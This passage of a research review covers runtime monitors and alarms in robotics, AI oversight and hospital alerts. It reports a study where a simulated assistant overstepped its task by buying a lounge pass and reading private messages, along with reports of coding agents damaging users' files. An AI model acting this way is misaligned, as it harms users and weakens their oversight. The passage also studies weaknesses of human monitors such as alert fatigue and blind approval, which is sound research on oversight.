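The first row shows how many outcomes change with almost no intervention. Astra recovered more than twice as many runs as the control, so chance explains only part of its effect. All 11 successes lost with Astra were also lost in the control, so the interventions may not have caused those losses.

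The same rules added 8 to 10 points to each of five policies on a smaller set of 50 scenes. But the monitor made an average of 71 requests to the vision-language model per run, and waiting for replies took 87 percent of the running time. A simulator can be paused during these waits, but they would make a physical robot much slower, and objects around it might move in the meantime.

Detecting a failure was often easier than fixing it. The robot completed the task in 20 of the 65 runs where the model took over the arm, though these were probably the harder runs. Shen and colleagues also cite a study of another policy, MemoryVLA, in which researchers predicted failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably raised the success rate.

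The timing of the response also matters. *Back to the Familiar Future* reports a success rate of 74.0 percent when recovery started at the known moment of the disturbance, and 64.4 percent when the system had to infer that moment.

To replan usefully, a system also needs information about what went wrong. In *STeP* (2026), a robot had to close a drawer blocked by a ketchup bottle. After a failed attempt, the system asked a vision-language model for a new plan. The system succeeded in 11 of 20 trials when the model received a record of how far the drawer had moved, and in 4 of 20 without that record.

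### Whether stopping saves time

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested whether alarms are worth acting on. They saved the simulator's state every few steps, then returned to each saved moment and tried different responses. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 of 481 tasks. In only 14 of those failures, the policy would probably have succeeded by carrying on from at least one of the saved moments. A fixed routine, in which the arm paused, let go of any object and drew back, raised that number to 33. When the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, the same routine reduced the number from 50 of 51 failures to 43.

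Alarms often came too late. When the routine could help, it typically had to start by around step 64 of 220, but the monitor that detects a motionless arm raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

Stopping and restarting a run avoids the need to recover, but each false alarm adds a reset. The researchers assumed that a reset is equivalent to ten typical successful attempts. A perfect detector that stopped every failing run immediately would save the equivalent of about 0.23 resets per failing run, because the run would otherwise continue to the time limit. OpenVLA-OFT had about 16 failures for every 100 successes, so the detector would save about 3.6 resets over that period. A false alarm adds the equivalent of roughly 1.2 resets, including the repeated attempt, so three false alarms per 100 successes would cancel the benefit.

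On the two full-strength policies, none of the real monitors clearly saved time compared with never intervening. Switching from a reset to the recovery routine greatly reduced the time lost to alarms, but still did not produce a clear gain. On a weakened policy that failed 34 percent of the time, the detector modelled on *SAFE* saved a little time. These results apply to failures that only waste time. If a failing robot could break something or hurt someone, each early stop would be worth far more.

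Whether a failure detector saves time can depend on how long a reset takes. Suppose a robot arm at a table normally takes 20 seconds per attempt, but one attempt in ten fails and runs to a 60-second limit. A detector stops 80 percent of the failures after 20 seconds and also stops 5 percent of the sound attempts. The arm can simply freeze when stopped, and putting the part back and repeating the lost work takes 30 seconds. Over 100 attempts, the detector saves 320 seconds on failures and loses 135 on false alarms. If a person had to walk over and each false alarm took 210 seconds, the false alarms would lose 945 seconds and the work would go faster without the detector.

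### Handing control to a simpler controller

A safety override only has to detect when the robot is about to leave the range in which a backup can still keep it safe, so it doesn't need to predict whether the task will fail. One such design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system runs.

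The design combines a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. At each step, the monitor calculates where the next action could take the machine. If the safe controller might be unable to prevent an accident from there, it takes over immediately. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the high-performance controller resumes control once the machine is safe and stable.

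For example, a warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to apply the brakes 1.2 metres from an obstacle. Designers who allow for a wet floor by assuming half the braking power have to increase that distance to 2.2 metres, so the robot slows down much earlier even when the floor is dry.

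*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not have to be able to do the task. This makes it easier to verify, but the robot makes no progress while a controller that can only brake is in charge. If the learned controller then repeats the action that triggered the override, the robot may never finish. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the learned one to reduce unnecessary handovers.

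In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, a similar override is called a shield. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites 2018 work by Alshiekh and colleagues for the idea. If the controller proposes an action that is not on the list of allowed actions for that situation, the shield blocks it or substitutes an allowed one.

A shield can improve learning as well as safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in two simulated grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few accidents, while the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents. In the second, an opponent tried to catch the agent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed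 low, while the shielded agent could concentrate on reaching the goal. Both worlds are small enough for a program to calculate the risk of every action, which requires an exact model that a robot in a kitchen doesn't have.

Shields can also make a task impossible. If the only path to the goal runs beside the lava and the shield requires a gap of one square, the agent will avoid the lava but never reach the goal. Shen and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their kitchen tests. They examined 35 cases in which the monitor intervened immediately after a recorded error. The robot still failed to complete the step in 13 of them, and in six of those 13, the system's safety rules had blocked a retry or a return of control to the policy.

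Even a safe response to an alarm, such as hovering, uses battery power that a drone needs for its task. Suppose a delivery drone has 20 minutes of battery and a 16-minute round trip, and each alarm makes it hover for a minute while an operator looks at the images. Four false alarms use up the reserve, and a fifth forces it to land early. If the monitor checks once a second and raises a false alarm on 0.5 percent of checks, it will raise about five per flight. If the alarms are independent, about half of all flights would end in an early landing.

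To keep early landings below 1 percent of flights, the rate would have to be about 0.13 percent of checks. An early landing also needs clear ground below, and if a faulty camera triggered the alarm, the drone may have to find that ground with the same camera.

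## Experiments with people who receive warnings, abstentions or approval requests

In most of the experiments on software agents and robots, a program responded to the alarm. Many monitors instead pass a warning, a deferred case or an approval request to a person. The theory treats that person as a fallback with a known accuracy, but people's accuracy can depend on how the case reaches them.

### Clinicians who know that the AI has deferred

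Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on written cases of acute respiratory failure. This severe shortness of breath is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or the chronic lung disease COPD. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each has its own treatment, so every case requires three decisions. The 45 cases came from real patients, whose records at least four physicians had reviewed to establish the causes.

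Each clinician decided the first three cases without AI and the next six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see only those the researchers thought likely to help. In place of the other predictions, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you". They first had to confirm that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the condition.

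The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which of the AI's predictions to withhold, so the study shows how people respond to a very good monitor. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and about nine in ten of those were wrong. Of the other 107, 91 percent were right. The table covers only decisions on the 28 cases selected for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
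|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed in diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. Unneeded treatments fell back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed 11 points above it, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses rose by 7 points, which could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment.

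They suggest two explanations. Clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the AI found nothing, despite the instructions. Or the predictions still on the screen may make clinicians think of the predicted conditions more readily than the one the AI left out.

Experience with decision-support software may help clinicians when a system withholds its predictions. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such software before, treatment accuracy was 61 percent both when they worked alone and when predictions were withheld. Among the other 181, it was 64 percent alone and 55 percent with predictions withheld. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

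These results undercut the assumption, made in CoDoC and the other simulated deferral studies, that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would without AI. For every 100 needed treatments on which the AI deferred, a simulation based on that assumption would have predicted that clinicians would miss 31, but in the experiment they missed 42. The assumption may hold better for simpler tasks. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2022 wildlife conservation study in which deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. People in that study saw either all of the AI's output or none of it.

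Withholding predictions still seems to have helped overall. Weighting the results for the 28 withheld and 107 remaining predictions by the size of each group gives a treatment accuracy of about 73 percent without AI, 75 percent with every prediction shown and 77 percent with the doubtful ones withheld. A real monitor would make more mistakes about what to withhold. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with them.

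The clinicians also made limited use of the good predictions. On the 107 that both groups saw, the clinicians' accuracy was 81 percent when the AI showed every prediction and 83 percent when it withheld the doubtful ones. Following all 107 would have given 91 percent.

### People as monitors of a coding agent

When a coding agent asks for permission before each command, the user is the runtime monitor. In August 2026, Anthropic compared people in this role with its automatic reviewer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

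The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automatic reviewer blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 commands that the reviewer allowed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People were also a poor second check because they caught only 5 percent of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked.

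The testers' detection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's did not change. This looks like alert fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether the planted prompt's position was random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, although they approve 97 percent of prompts in real use. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether a few people are reliably vigilant or whether catching one makes people more alert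 to the next.

Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, and its article doesn't explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the examples used to develop the reviewer, the 89 percent would overstate how well it detects other dangers. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Even so, people would have to be more than six times as careful with their own code to match the reviewer's detection rate. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that the reviewer is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it would still have let 11 percent of the commands through.

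### Why some people catch more

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found much higher detection rates among 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the task required, for example buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

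People asked to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones. In a second group, a language model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight that the task required and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones and three that were not excessive. Users in that group blocked 53.9 percent of the excessive actions, which was no better than the result without the model. The model did reduce the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and the average time spent on them from 142 to 120 seconds.

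A third group wrote rules in advance for categories of action such as spending money. They blocked only about 40 percent of the excessive actions. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask for approval, and they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most users let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which Yan counts as excessive because nobody had asked for the call. Excluding that call, the first two groups blocked about 68 and 60 percent of the remaining excessive actions.

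Several differences could explain the gap between Yan's results and Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw at most 18 plain-language prompts, seven of which described something excessive. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones, and had to recognise the danger from the command itself.

Commands can be hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. These reports do not show how often user review prevented damage.

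People also miss problems when they make an effort to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied considerably between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same.

All of these experiments simplify the work of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that controlled studies in this field mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Developers can also oversee an agent without approving each step. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

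### How reliable an alarm has to be

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked how many errors an alarm can make before it does more harm than good. In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70 percent of the time. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at about 75 percent and add that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

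This threshold is hard to apply to rare failures. In the first section's example, the monitor was correct about 99 percent of the time, but 92 percent of its alarms were false.

An aid's overall reliability also doesn't show whether its errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of these two kinds of error in an experiment with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. Some students had no aid, and others had one of three aids that announced when the gauge was out of range. One aid was always right, and the other two were right in 60 percent of trials.

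| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the students told real failures from normal readings. Students whose aid gave many false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed many failures did not differ significantly from those with no aid in speed or accuracy, even though their aid was also below the 70 percent threshold.

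Dixon and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is not checking the gauge while the aid is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. The results for misses fit this prediction. Students whose aid often missed failures watched the gauge more closely, but responded to alarms as quickly as students with a perfect aid.

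False alarms reduced both. The students took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, although this aid never missed a failure, and they did worse on the joystick task. Each group had only eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

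Even a highly accurate aid may help less than it should. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no judgments with an aid that reported its level of certainty and could be right about 93 percent of the time (a sensitivity of 3). The combined performance was still poor because people made too little use of the aid. Pairs of people working together combined their judgments much more efficiently.

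### Why air traffic controllers did not ignore true alerts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true alerts or responded more slowly, a "cry wolf" effect often blamed on false alarms. Controllers at these centres did leave more alerts unanswered. The study used records of 495 alerts from actual operations, each warning that aircraft were getting too close to each other. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent between centres.

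About 44 percent of the alarms in the student experiment were false, almost the same as the controllers' 45 percent, so the share of false alarms cannot explain why the students suffered from them and the controllers did not.

A better explanation is that the controllers were already watching the aircraft and often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. They therefore learned little from an alert and could quickly judge whether it was true. The students had to leave the joystick task and work out a difficult reading each time. Controllers were also less likely to act on alerts about conflicts that were hard to picture, which suggests that ease of checking matters.

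The alerts also add less because controllers act independently of them. If a controller has already changed the flight path, even a true alert comes too late to help. The system is most useful when the controller has missed the conflict or can't easily see it. Wickens and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the alert rules largely unchanged and improving support for conflicts that are hard to visualise.

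The study compared centres that may have differed in other ways, and it cannot show what happens when almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false.

Estimates of the false alert rate also depend on how a false alert is defined. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings at US centres for high-altitude traffic were nuisances. Their estimate depends partly on whether controllers responded, so it can't show whether controllers ignored alerts they should have acted on.

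An agent's user is usually in a worse position than a controller. The user of a coding agent may not have followed its work, and checking a command can require reading a script or looking up an unfamiliar option. If almost all requests are harmless, approving them without reading saves time and rarely has visible consequences.

### Trust that rises and trust that fits

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, which in research on AI advice means acting on what the system provides. Either can increase without improving people's decisions.

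Suppose an assistant is right 80 percent of the time and its users are right 60 percent of the time on their own, with independent errors. If users accept a random 70 percent of the assistant's answers and otherwise use their own, they are right 74 percent of the time. Accepting 90 percent raises this to 78 percent. But if the assistant is right only half the time, the same increase in reliance lowers users' accuracy from 53 to 51 percent.

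Users who accept 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones do better with each assistant. They are right 85 percent of the time with the first and 69 percent with the second.

Showing uncertainty does not always produce this kind of selective reliance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing people how unsure a language model is. Marking uncertainty for individual tokens led people to agree with the model more often but did not help them detect its errors. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty for the relations between items in an answer also lowered confidence, and led people to follow fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have used the display as a substitute for checking.

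Other results are mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that only some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on a model when they should. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that, in several languages, people rely too much on overconfident answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they provide little support.

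Access to an AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) designed questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People who had access to this advice almost never chose "I don't know", whether they had requested it or it appeared automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and almost twice as confident.

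Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Because the AI was always wrong, the experiment didn't test whether people would follow good advice appropriately. It does show a weakness in warnings that leave the wrong answer on the screen, since seeing the answer can discourage people from doubting it.

### How people respond when an AI declines to answer

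People might trust an AI's answers more if it sometimes abstains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the adviser would give advice only when it was likely to help, and the adviser gave none for two decisions.

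The researchers then measured how often people switched to the adviser's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance was 38 percent with constant advice and 53 percent with the selective adviser. Among everyone else, it was 73 percent with constant advice and 68 percent with the selective adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. About a quarter of the participants rated their skills highly, so the two effects almost cancel out overall.

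The confident users reported less mental effort with the selective adviser, which may explain why they were more open to its advice. However, the adviser chose at random when to stay silent, and all its advice was sound in both conditions, so the users were responding to how it seemed to behave rather than to more reliable advice. An ineffective monitor that abstained at random could have the same effect. Wolczynski and colleagues found some evidence that the confident users' decisions also improved, but this result was exploratory, and the same openness could have made their decisions worse if the advice had been less reliable.

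Two decisions on which the selective adviser stayed silent also complicate the comparison. On both, the constant adviser recommended an option that was just as good as another sound option, whatever the person had chosen. Confident users may have found this unhelpful and so trusted the constant adviser less.

A larger experiment found that refusals did not increase trust. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions with answers from an AI that never refused, refused twice or refused four times. People did not rate the answers as more accurate when the AI sometimes refused, and they were right, because half of the answers were false in every condition. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would notice if refusals did make the remaining answers more reliable.

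Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, but were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. Training models on users' ratings may therefore favor false answers over honest refusals. With two refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the increase was small and could be due to chance.

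*Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an AI assistant for policy and development research that replies "I don't know" when its sources do not support an answer. One user called such replies very useful. Another said they were "just going to go and use Google" if the assistant kept answering that way.

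## Hospital trials and studies of clinical alerts

For more than twenty years, hospitals have used software that interrupts staff with warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering system may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. These alerts check doctors' orders, not an AI system, but they show how people respond to warnings over months and years, which short experiments can't.

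### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. A high override rate does not prove that doctors have stopped paying attention, although many researchers attribute such rates to alert fatigue. If only a tenth of alerts call for a change, a doctor who reads every one carefully will override 90 percent of them. An override can also be the right decision, for instance when the doctor knows that the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble.

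Researchers tell good overrides from bad ones by asking pharmacists or doctors to review patients' records against written criteria. The table shows results from one outpatient study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
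| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Reduced kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but they made eleven times as many inappropriate overrides of kidney alerts as of allergy alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

The share of overrides of drug interaction alerts that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent across studies. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed, so the range probably reflects different criteria, alerts and patients. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

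### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test two explanations of alert fatigue. The first is overload, in which people receive more alerts than they can sort through, many of them uninformative. The second is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing a particular alert as they get used to it. Fewer and better alerts would help with overload, whereas desensitisation would require retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

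Each year, a typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and almost 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted about 19 percent of the reminders and less than 1 percent of the drug alerts. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent lower likelihood of acceptance. A five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was associated with a 10 percent lower likelihood. The number of patients or visits had no clear association with acceptance.

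If desensitisation were the main cause, acceptance of a new reminder should peak early and then decline. Ancker and colleagues could follow six new reminders long enough to check, and only one showed this pattern. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients seen late in the season had probably already received the vaccine elsewhere.

These results favour overload as the explanation, but they don't rule out good judgment. Sicker patients trigger more reminders, and a doctor treating several illnesses in one visit may sensibly postpone a routine test. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode its repeats 88 percent of the time, which could be habit or a decision they had already thought through. Ancker and colleagues could not check which overrides were appropriate. Their test of desensitisation was also small, and the clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year.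 They cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

Removing poor alerts is an obvious remedy, but its effect on attention is hard to measure. At one children's hospital, pharmacists overrode 93 percent of drug interaction alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86 percent afterwards. The pharmacists may have started paying more attention. But the rate would have fallen by the same amount with no change in their behaviour if the hospital had removed half of the alerts and the pharmacists had always overridden those. They would have accepted 7 out of 100 alerts before the change and 7 out of 50 after it.

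A hospital could also use a model to choose which alerts to show. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained a neural network on 6,453 prescriptions from a Taiwanese hospital to predict whether the doctor would accept an alert. Hiding the alerts it predicted doctors would reject would remove about 83 percent of the alerts they rejected and 13 percent of those they accepted. But the network learns from doctors' decisions, including their mistakes. If it were trained on the outpatients in the table, it would learn to hide most kidney alerts, even though doctors were usually wrong to override them.

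### Sepsis alarms with many alerts and many missed cases

A sepsis alarm is harder to judge than a drug alert because it predicts a condition that may not have developed yet. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it widely.

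The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) describes one of the first large tests, on almost 40,000 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The tool raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis, a precision of 12 percent. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent of the total. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

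Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way can score well by identifying patients who doctors already suspect have sepsis, but alerts about those patients come too late to be much use.

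Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, its precision was 13 to 26 percent, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the original. But many of the true alerts came long before sepsis began. Staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed it within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but left precision low.

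An alert threshold that works in one hospital may also fail in another. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version improved patients' health.

### Alarms followed by lower mortality

Adams and colleagues (2022) measured deaths in their study of TREWS, a sepsis alarm developed at Johns Hopkins University. The alarm monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alarm flagged before anyone had started antibiotics. After adjustment for the patients' condition, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

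All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones and cannot show what would have happened without the alert. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts quickly when the signs of sepsis were obvious, and they might have treated those patients just as quickly without an alert. An understaffed ward could respond late and also provide worse care in other ways. Statistical adjustment removes such differences only as far as the records capture them.

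COMPOSER, a sepsis alarm from the University of California San Diego, includes a runtime monitor that checks whether a patient's data resemble stored examples of patients with or without sepsis. If they don't, for instance because many test results are missing, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction.

In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) tested COMPOSER on records from two health systems. It abstained on about 20 percent of time windows from patients without sepsis and 8 percent of time windows from patients with sepsis. Typically, only about 1 percent of patients with sepsis had no prediction at all in the relevant period. At the second health system, COMPOSER raised 78 to 86 percent fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network.

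It isn't clear how much of this reduction came from abstaining, because the two networks also differed in other ways. In the intensive care units, false alarms fell by 86 percent, but precision rose only from 23.0 to 24.3 percent. The detection rate was held at 80 percent for both networks, so precision should have risen much more. The two results are probably based on different ways of counting alarms.

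*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared sepsis mortality before and after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. It covered 5,065 patients from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. A statistical model based on trends from the earlier period predicted a mortality rate of 11.4 percent without the alarm. The actual rate was 9.5 percent, which is 1.9 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths than predicted. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments and tests was 53.4 percent, compared with an expected 48.4 percent.

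More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality actually fell by 0.8 points from 10.3 percent before the launch, a drop that could easily be due to chance. It fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

The number of patients who met the definition of sepsis also increased, from 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 a day after it, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. The definition requires staff to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt those orders. If the alarm led staff to treat more patients with mild infections, the death rate among patients counted as having sepsis would fall even if the alarm saved no one. The patients' recorded severity was the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation. Infections may also have been more common after the launch,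 because that period ran from December to April. Boussina and colleagues did not measure whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

### Sepsis trials with a control group

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes one with 598 sepsis patients in a US emergency department. In the treatment group, a warning from the same Epic model that performed poorly in the Michigan test appeared in the patient's record, and a pharmacist received an automatic notification. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group.

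The review also covers a trial in a Thai hospital that randomised groups of patients and included 574 sepsis cases. The alarm raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent. The median time fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, because the hospital was already treating most patients quickly, which left less room for improvement.

The largest randomised test used a much simpler alarm, a short rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. In a trial published in December 2024, Arabi and colleagues introduced this electronic sepsis screening to 45 wards in Saudi Arabia in random order, covering about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with the alarm switched on (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 23 percent). This is good evidence that a sepsis alarm can save lives without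 a sophisticated model.

Other controlled studies found weaker evidence of benefit. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), a review of research on hospital prediction tools, includes one randomised sepsis trial that found lower mortality but had only 142 patients. It also includes a study by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. In a study by Verma and colleagues, mortality fell after the tool's introduction, but when the researchers also accounted for changes in a comparison group, the estimate became too uncertain to rule out no effect.

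*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues, combined 18 studies that measured mortality. The risk of death was 19 percent lower with an alert system (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 29 percent). At the average mortality of 14 percent, this would mean two or three fewer deaths per 100 patients. Admissions to intensive care did not clearly change. The studies varied in design, and any simple before-and-after comparisons among them have the same weaknesses as the COMPOSER study.

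### Breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and they discuss the case if either finds something suspicious. About six women in a thousand have a cancer that screening finds, so most of this work confirms that nothing is wrong. An AI system can sort the scans by how suspicious they look so radiologists can concentrate on the more difficult ones.

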